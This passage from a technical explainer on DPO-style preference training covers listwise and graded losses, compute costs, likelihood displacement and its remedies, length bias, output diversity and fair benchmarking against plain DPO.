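The approximation also changes what the model learns. The exact loss always pushes both good responses up, whereas in this example Mult-DPO pushes the first by −0.01, the second by +0.39 and the bad one by −0.37. Its loss is lowest when all the good responses have the same implicit reward, so it pulls back the one with the highest reward. This does little harm for answers A and B about the blue sky, which are almost equally good, but it would be a mistake if one of two acceptable answers were much better.

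Finer grades reduce that problem. The multi-level extension, Mult²-DPO, takes groups G₁ to G_M in order of preference. In the Plackett-Luce model, the probability of the grouped order splits into one factor per boundary:

$$P(G_1 \succ G_2 \succ \dots \succ G_M) = \prod_{g=1}^{M-1} P\big(G_g \succ G_{g+1}\cup\dots\cup G_M\big)$$

Each factor has a good set and a bad set, so the same approximation applies to each, and the total loss is the sum of the factors' losses. With two excellent answers, three acceptable ones and two poor ones, the first factor places the excellent answers above the other five, and the second places the acceptable answers above the poor ones. At the start of training, each excellent answer gets a push of +0.71, each acceptable one +0.11 and each poor one −0.89. This loss, if applied to M-DPO's four levels, would compare strong accepts with weak ones, which M-DPO never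 pairs.

### From film recommendations to written answers

Zhu and colleagues tested the method with small Qwen2.5 models on film ratings, book ratings and requests for recommendations on Reddit. The score in the table, NDCG@5, is a version of discounted cumulative gain that runs from 0 to 1 and covers the first five recommendations:

| Model and method | Books | Films | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
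| 0.5B, SFT (BigRec) | 0.078 | 0.066 | 0.104 |
| 0.5B, DPO on one pair | 0.039 | 0.043 | 0.082 |
| 0.5B, DPO on all good-bad pairs | 0.086 | 0.062 | 0.096 |
| 0.5B, Mult-DPO | 0.095 | 0.065 | 0.110 |
| 3B, SFT (BigRec) | 0.111 | 0.075 | 0.123 |
| 3B, DPO on one pair | 0.087 | 0.056 | 0.092 |
| 3B, DPO on all good-bad pairs | 0.125 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| 3B, Mult-DPO | 0.129 | 0.075 | 0.137 |

Mult-DPO's large lead over DPO on one pair per prompt is weak evidence about the loss, since Mult-DPO had many more items per prompt. The fair comparison is with DPO on all good-bad pairs, which Mult-DPO beat in all six cases by 0.003 to 0.022. The standard errors are 0.002 to 0.0035, so the gains on Reddit are convincing, but the smallest gains could be noise (films with the 0.5B model and books with the 3B model). Mult-DPO also barely differed from SFT on films, despite the paper's claim that it surpasses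 SFT.

On the film data, dividing items into four groups by rating raised the 0.5B model's score from 0.065 to 0.073. The 0.065 score matches the earlier run, which used only top-rated and unrated films. The four-group version apparently also learned from films with intermediate ratings, so some of the improvement may come from the additional data.

None of these results involve written answers, and they would carry over only under several conditions. Answers with the same grade would have to be nearly equal in quality. The grades would have to be reliable across answers of different lengths and styles, since a log-ratio adds up over hundreds of tokens in an answer but only a few in a film title. The benefit would also have to extend from ranking to writing, because a recommender only has to order a fixed catalog, while a chat model has to produce a good answer that may resemble none in its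 training data.

Mathematics and code come closest to meeting the first two conditions, because a program can assign the grades. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, apply graded groups to language-model solutions in a method called GraphDPO. If five of eight solutions are correct and three are wrong, a strict ranking implies 28 comparisons, of which 13 are between solutions with the same result. Training on an arbitrary order for these would teach the model meaningless preferences. GraphDPO compares each solution only with those in worse groups:

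$$\ell_i = -\,\hat r_i + \log\!\Big(\exp \hat r_i + \sum_{j\,\text{worse than}\,i}\exp \hat r_j\Big)$$

Unlike Mult-DPO, it excludes same-grade solutions from one another's sums, so it never pulls them toward equality. In the example with two good responses and one bad one, it reduces to ordinary DPO on the two good-bad pairs and pushes both good responses up.

Liu, Sun and colleagues report that GraphDPO consistently beat pairwise DPO and listwise methods on GSM8K, MATH and the programming problems in APPS. These results are better evidence for language-model responses than any recommender result. However, GraphDPO can also rank a verified solution above the model's own attempts and give that solution extra weight early in training. Pairs formed only from the model's attempts don't include it, so a comparison of losses needs to leave it out or supply it to both methods.

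Language-model developers might not need Mult-DPO's approximation, because they seldom have more than a few good responses per prompt. With four good responses, the exact formula has only 16 terms.

### What lists cost

Training on a list of K responses takes more responses per prompt than training on a single pair, and more computation per update. Nearly all of that computation goes into running the K responses through the policy, and an efficient implementation of all-pairs DPO needs the same K runs. Several papers emphasize that their losses need a number of operations proportional to K instead of K², but this saves very little because these operations combine numbers the model has already produced.

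Zhu and colleagues found that Mult-DPO took about as long as ordinary DPO, but this depends on long prompts and short items. They estimate the cost of attention (the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another) for c candidates as proportional to

$$N_x^2 + c\,N_x N_i + c\,N_i^2$$

where N_x is the length of the prompt, processed only once, and N_i the length of an item. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and items of 10 tokens, 20 candidates cost 1.2 times as much as two. With a prompt of 100 tokens and answers of 500, they cost almost 10 times as much.

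Memory can be a tighter limit than time. In a list loss, each response's gradient depends on all the other responses, so a simple program stores the intermediate results for every response until the update. A second method first computes all the log-probabilities without storing those results, uses them to calculate each response's weight in the gradient, and then processes the responses one by one. This uses about as much memory as training on single responses but runs each response through the policy twice.

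Labeling costs depend on who supplies the labels. With a reward model that scores responses individually, a list costs no more to label than pairs formed from the same responses. The labeling model in LiPO compares responses in pairs, so its work grows with the square of the list's length. For a consistent human rater, the minimum number of comparisons that guarantees a result for seven responses is:

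| What the rater provides | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| The best and the worst | 9 |
| The best two, in order | 8 |
| A full ranking | 13 |
| A separate judgment on every pair | 21 |

Grading each response takes seven judgments and no comparisons, but the rater has to apply the same standard throughout.

Raters make mistakes, most often between neighbours in the middle of a ranking. Training on only the best and worst responses is unaffected by these mistakes. At the start of training on all pairs from seven ranked responses, swapping any two neighbours changes the push on each by 17% of the total upward push. With the Plackett-Luce loss, the change is 7% for the top two, 15% for the fourth and fifth, and 44% for the bottom two. The Plackett-Luce loss is therefore slightly less sensitive than all-pairs DPO to errors in the middle, but much more sensitive to the order of the two worst responses,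 which developers usually care about least.

Stopping the Plackett-Luce product after the first two choices removes this sensitivity. The other five responses are then pushed down equally, regardless of their order. Graded groups also make errors within a group harmless, although a response in the wrong group is still compared incorrectly with several others. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps the full ranking but treats it as uncertain. Haldar and colleagues discarded every ranking in which neighbouring scores were too close, so their results apply to unusually clean lists.

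## Checking whether training worked

Training software for DPO usually plots three curves: the loss, the average margin, and the reward accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. All three show how well the policy separates the two responses in each pair, but not what answers the policy now writes.

Because the loss depends only on the margin, two policies can have the same loss and order a pair the same way even if one raises the probability of the chosen response and the other lowers it. At β = 0.1, log-ratios of +5 for the chosen response and −5 for the rejected one give a margin of 1, a loss of 0.313 and a correctly ordered pair. Log-ratios of −5 and −15 give the same results, but the chosen response is then 148 times less probable than under the reference model, instead of 148 times more probable.

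Computing the loss on held-out pairs reveals memorization but doesn't solve this problem. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with many combinations of learning rate and β. On a scale from 0 (the best combination) to 1 (the worst), the combination with the lowest validation loss scored an average of 0.62 on chat benchmarks and 0.50 on benchmarks with fixed answers. For the smallest model, the combination with the lowest loss was the worst one for chat.

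Validation loss doesn't reliably predict benchmark results, partly because β appears in the loss, so the same log-ratios give different losses at different values of β. Even when learning rates were compared at a fixed β, the rank correlation between low validation loss and good benchmark results ranged from −0.67 to 0.67, depending on the model.

The curves still help identify a run that has failed outright, such as one whose margin never moves. A developer can learn more by separately plotting the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, which training already computes for the loss, and by generating answers to a fixed set of prompts at each checkpoint.

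### When the chosen response loses probability

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term likelihood displacement for training that lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses. This is harmless if the probability moves to good paraphrases of those responses, but harmful if it moves to much worse answers.

In experiments with one prompt and one-word answers, Razin and colleagues found that DPO can make the preferred answer less likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, while variants such as "yes" became more likely. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the probability of "Yes", the opposite answer, rose sharply.

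The cause lies in how a language model represents words. It turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding, and scores each possible next token by the dot product of this vector with the token's own vector. DPO moves the hidden embedding along the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Suppose that "No" is (−2, 0), "Never" is (−3, 1) and "Yes" is (2, 0). The direction of the update is then (1, −1). A small step changes the scores in proportion to −2 for "No", −4 for "Never" and +2 for "Yes". "No" does gain on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains on both. (Real training also changes the token vectors, which partly protects the chosen word.)

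For longer responses, the similarity of the hidden embeddings matters too. Let S_w be the sum of the hidden embeddings at every token of the chosen response and S_l the same sum for the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle S_w, S_l\rangle - \lVert S_w\rVert^2$$

The first term estimates how much lowering the rejected response's probability also lowers the chosen one's. The second estimates how much training on the chosen response raises its probability. A high score therefore predicts displacement. If the two responses have similar embeddings but the rejected one is twice as long, S_l is about 2S_w and the score is positive; if the rejected one is half as long, the score is negative. Razin and colleagues also provide a length-normalized version for filtering data, so that the filter doesn't simply select by length.

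In tests on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs at five levels of similarity, the higher a group's CHES score, the more probability its chosen responses lost. In the groups with low scores, the chosen responses gained probability. Edit distance didn't predict displacement, so changing very few words, as Jiang and colleagues do in their edited pairs, isn't a danger in itself.

The most worrying result comes from safety training. Razin and colleagues had two chat models answer unsafe prompts and built preference pairs from the answers, favoring refusals. The models already refused most of the time, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar drops on test prompts. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized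 scores raised refusal rates instead. A dataset with a sensible label on every pair can therefore train the opposite of the intended behavior, and someone checking only the margin would not notice.

It is less clear how common such damage is outside safety training. Razin and colleagues think displacement is often harmless in general instruction following, because DPO improves models there. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO made mathematics and reasoning worse, and points out that only a few responses to such problems are correct, so displaced probability is likely to shift to a wrong one. However, Olmo 3's mathematics scores rose after DPO.

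Two later papers look for other causes. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that much of the fall comes from a few outlying tokens with very low probability, and adds a regularization term that keeps the chosen responses at about their original likelihood. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove that the DPO loss also follows from an objective that penalizes changes in probability only for the responses in the dataset. The penalty for each response depends on t log t, where t is the policy's probability for that response divided by the reference model's. This is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37, instead of at t = 1. If some unseen response has at least as high a reward as the ones in the data, the best policy under this objective lowers every response in the data, including the chosen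 ones, to 37% of its original probability or less. The proof shows that the loss permits this outcome, but not that training will reach it.

Pipano and colleagues' alternative, SquaredPO, uses (log t)²/2, where t is a response's probability divided by its original probability. This function is lowest at t = 1. In effect, SquaredPO divides β by t separately for each response, so a chosen response that loses probability gets a larger β. As a side effect, the chosen response's contribution to the margin peaks when its probability is e times the original, and beyond that point the loss pushes the probability back down. They report less displacement than with DPO and competitive performance.

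### Remedies and their costs

A developer can also change the loss so that it depends on the chosen response's own probability. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, compare three ways of doing this. The simplest adds the SFT loss, or negative log-likelihood (NLL), on the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO+NLL}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

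DPO-Positive (DPOP) subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen response is less probable than under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPOP}} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r_w - \hat r_l - \lambda\max(0, -\hat r_w)\big)$$

Bounded-DPO (BDPO), the researchers' own method, limits what the loss can gain from the rejected response. It replaces the policy's probability of that response with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's:

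$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BDPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

With λ = 0.5, the second fraction never falls below one half, so the rejected response can add at most 0.69β to the margin. After that, only a more probable chosen response lowers the loss. All three losses distinguish the two policies from the start of the section. In the table, β = 0.1 and N is the chosen response's NLL under the reference model:

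| Loss | Log-ratios −5 and −15 | Log-ratios +5 and −5 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| DPO+NLL, α = 1 | N + 5.31 | N − 4.69 |
| DPOP, λ = 5 | 1.70 | 0.31 |
| BDPO, λ = 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.45 |

These losses reuse probabilities that DPO already computes, so they add almost no computing time, but each has a setting to tune and its own drawback.

The NLL term can dominate training. With β = 0.1 and α = 1, its gradient on the chosen response is 20 times as large as DPO's at the start of training, and the ratio grows as DPO's weight shrinks. The model then mostly imitates the chosen responses, which is a problem when they are worse than its own answers, as in the weak-teacher datasets on which SFT lowered scores.

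DPOP's penalty disappears once the chosen response is back at its original probability, so the rest of the margin can still come from making the rejected response less likely. In a small simulation by Cho and colleagues, the chosen response's probability hardly rose for one prompt, and DPOP still made some responses that weren't in the data more likely.

BDPO learns less from the rejected response than DPO does. With λ = 0.5, it initially pushes that response down half as hard. In return, BDPO guarantees that when training on a single pair, the chosen response keeps at least a fraction 1 − λ of its original probability. This holds if the loss only falls, because the margin starts at zero. With many pairs, the average loss can fall while the loss on one pair rises, so the guarantee no longer holds for each pair.

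Cho and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback for the IFEval columns and on a reasoning dataset for GSM8K:

| Loss | IFEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B | IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO+NLL | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPOP | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| BDPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

BDPO scores highest in every comparison, 1.5 to 2.5 points above DPO. The researchers ran each configuration once, so the order of the four losses is uncertain. In the refusal experiments, adding an SFT term also prevented the drop, but removing the pairs with high CHES scores raised refusal rates more. Computing the scores takes one pass through the data. Filtering discarded at least 85% of the pairs in these experiments, and when the researchers kept more than 15%, the refusal rate dropped again.

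### Length and other shortcuts

A response's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, so length affects the margin directly. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01, both in a chosen response of 400 tokens and in a rejected one of 100. The log-ratios are 4 and 1, which gives a margin of 0.3 at β = 0.1, although the policy has learned nothing that separates the two texts. Length-normalized DPO divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens:

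$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{norm}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The margin in the example is now zero. The ranking loss PRO also divides by length, according to the formula in the survey by Liu and colleagues. The drawback is that tokens in shorter responses get a stronger push. In the example, each token in the 100-token response gets four times the push of a token in the 400-token one.

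Normalization can't remove a length bias from the labels. If raters usually preferred the longer answer, the policy can still learn to write long answers. In the Qwen3 and Gemma2 datasets that Curci and colleagues built from two generators, the chosen response was typically 510 to 723 characters longer than the rejected one, compared with 64 in the judged data. They used the normalized loss throughout, but the model could still learn from this length difference.

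A developer can look for such clues before training by trying to predict the label without reading the answers:

1. Record the length of each response and its formatting, such as bold text, headings, lists and answer markers.
2. Subtract one response's features from the other's, putting the chosen response first in a random half of the pairs and second in the rest.
3. Train a logistic regression to tell which response won, and test it on prompts it hasn't seen.
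4. Repeat the test within each subject, because opposite habits in mathematics and code can cancel out overall.

Chance is 50%. A score well above that, such as the near-perfect separation Curci and colleagues found for some generators, is a warning. It doesn't establish a fault, because a good proof may need more lines than a bad one. A score near 50% rules out a problem only with the features on the list.

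A second check after training is to split reward accuracy by response length. Suppose the chosen response is longer in 80% of held-out pairs and shorter in the rest. If the policy orders 90% of the first group correctly but only 40% of the second, its overall accuracy is 80%, even though it does worse than chance on pairs where the shorter response was chosen.

### Variety of outputs

A model can pass all these checks and still give nearly the same answer every time. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation. It chose the name "Astrid" more than 10% of the time. They then trained it with DPO to prefer correctly formatted outputs to badly formatted ones, and sampled 10,000 outputs from each version. They measured variety as the number of distinct values divided by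 the number of valid outputs, which is averaged here over the three attributes. The last column multiplies the two before it:

| Model | Valid outputs | Distinct share | Distinct values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4,551 | 24.1% | about 1,100 |
| DPO | 9,925 | 20.4% | about 2,030 |
| Online DPO | 9,999 | 8.5% | about 850 |
| DivPO | 9,873 | 45.0% | about 4,440 |
| Online DivPO | 9,980 | 54.1% | about 5,400 |

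Lanchantin and colleagues read the falling share of distinct values among valid outputs as evidence that DPO narrows outputs. The evidence is strong for online DPO, which produced fewer distinct values than before from more than twice as many valid outputs. The evidence for ordinary DPO is weak because names repeat more as a sample grows, so a model with more valid outputs will have a lower share even if its range of names hasn't changed. Ordinary DPO also produced nearly twice as many distinct values as before.

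A story-writing test gives somewhat better evidence against ordinary DPO. Each model suggested keywords for a title 16 times, and the original Llama model turned each set into a one-paragraph story. The 16 stories contained 766 distinct words on average with the untrained model's keywords and 708 with the DPO model's.

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), the method in the last two rows of the table, keeps the DPO loss and changes only how the developer picks the pair. It samples many responses, scores them with a reward model, and uses a setting ρ to define a pool of good responses and a pool of bad ones. If scores run from 2 to 10 and ρ is 25%, the good pool holds everything from 8 up and the bad pool everything from 4 down. The chosen response is the most unusual one in the good pool, and the rejected response is the most typical one in the bad pool. The developer can measure how unusual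 a response is by how improbable it is under the model, for example, or by how rare its words are. With ρ = 0, DivPO pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one.

On the keywords, DivPO with ρ = 30% was 74.6% more varied than DPO, and its average reward was 6.4% lower. In the full stories, the same setting produced 814 distinct words, and its average reward was 0.160, compared with 0.164 for DPO and 0.161 for the untrained model. Higher values of ρ gave more variety but lower quality. The same reward model selected the pairs and measured the quality, so people might judge the trade-off differently.

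*DIVE* (2025) reports that the trained model's variety depends more on the variety of responses in the selected pairs than on that of the whole pool. It removes extreme outliers first, because the most unusual response is sometimes just a bad one. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) instead puts several answers into one response. The chosen response gives the same answer in different words, while the rejected response repeats itself.

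For mathematics, the number of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts is a better check of variety than the number of distinct words it uses. Olmo 3 solved more problems by this measure after DPO. With either measure, a developer has to draw the same number of valid samples at the same temperature before and after training.

### Comparing a new loss with plain DPO

Hyperparameter settings can affect results more than the choice of loss. With the 4B model, Mahadik and colleagues found a spread of 295 Elo points between the best and worst combinations of learning rate and β. Elo ratings come from head-to-head comparisons, and a lead of 295 points means winning about 84.5% of them. DPO's whole gain over SFT was 176 points, and the worst combinations scored below the SFT model. Researchers who tune their own loss carefully but run DPO with default settings could therefore report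 a large improvement that comes from tuning alone.

Borrowing settings from other work doesn't solve this. The best learning rate changed with model size, and good settings for one dataset didn't reliably suit another. They also depended on the goal: for the 4B model, the best learning rate for benchmarks with fixed answers was five times the best one for chat. A fair comparison needs at least the following:

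1. **The same starting model, prompts, responses and labels.** If the new loss uses a list of seven responses, plain DPO should train on the pairs from that list. If it also uses extra information, such as the levels in M-DPO, a further run with that information shuffled shows whether its content matters.
2. **Separate tuning of β and the learning rate.** Each loss should get the same number of trials, because the best of 30 runs will usually beat the best of five. The final test questions must stay out of this search. Curci and colleagues, for instance, tuned on the training questions of GSM8K and on a separate test of instruction following. Mahadik and colleagues found that the first 20% to 30% of a run already gives a useful ranking, which makes the search much cheaper.
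3. **Several random seeds.** Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, discovered a fault in the training software that made runs with different seeds identical, so it's worth confirming that the seed changes something.
4. **Length-controlled evaluation.** The average length of the answers belongs beside the win rate.
5. **A judge other than the one that labelled the data.** Otherwise the model may have learned that judge's tastes.

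Changing the judge can change scores considerably. Chat scores in the appendix to *Apertus 1.5* (2026) aren't comparable with those in the main report because the judges differ. Rankings can be more stable. For models of 1.7B and above, two judges ranked Mahadik and colleagues' nine shared settings almost identically, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.98. For the 0.6B model the correlation was −0.27, perhaps because its answers were too similar to tell apart. Judges that agree may still share a bias.

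Reported gains tend to shrink under such conditions. For instance, Xiao and colleagues' gain from sampling 400 responses mostly disappeared when compared with another team's result for ordinary DPO. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) found that many DPO variants, including CPO and KTO, failed to beat ordinary DPO on two base models, while its own method gained about 6 points. The papers that introduced those variants had also reported improvements.

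Li ran the largest of these comparisons, training a 1.5B Qwen model on pairs from GSM8K with DPO and 19 variants, using five seeds for each method. Plain DPO averaged 49.8%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points between seeds. With this much variation, two losses run once each would have to differ by more than 6 points to be two standard errors apart. With five seeds each, about 3 points would be enough.

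No variant beat DPO significantly after a correction for the number of tests. The correction is necessary because 19 independent tests at the usual 5% level would give at least one false success 62% of the time. But the correction also makes real gains harder to detect. ORPO, which combines preference training with SFT, scored 4.1 points higher than DPO, and the difference was still not significant, so the study doesn't show that all the losses are equally good.

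Li's comparison also breaks the second rule by giving every loss the same learning rate and a β of 0.1. This probably hurt SimPO, which divides log-probabilities by answer length and has no reference model. On a 100-token answer, its β of 0.1 scales the log-probabilities as a β of 0.001 would in ordinary DPO. SimPO came last of the five offline methods at 1.5B, with 38.7%, and first at 7B, with 85.8% against DPO's 83.9%. Li attributes the reversal to model size, but without separate tuning at each size, the shared settings could also have caused it.
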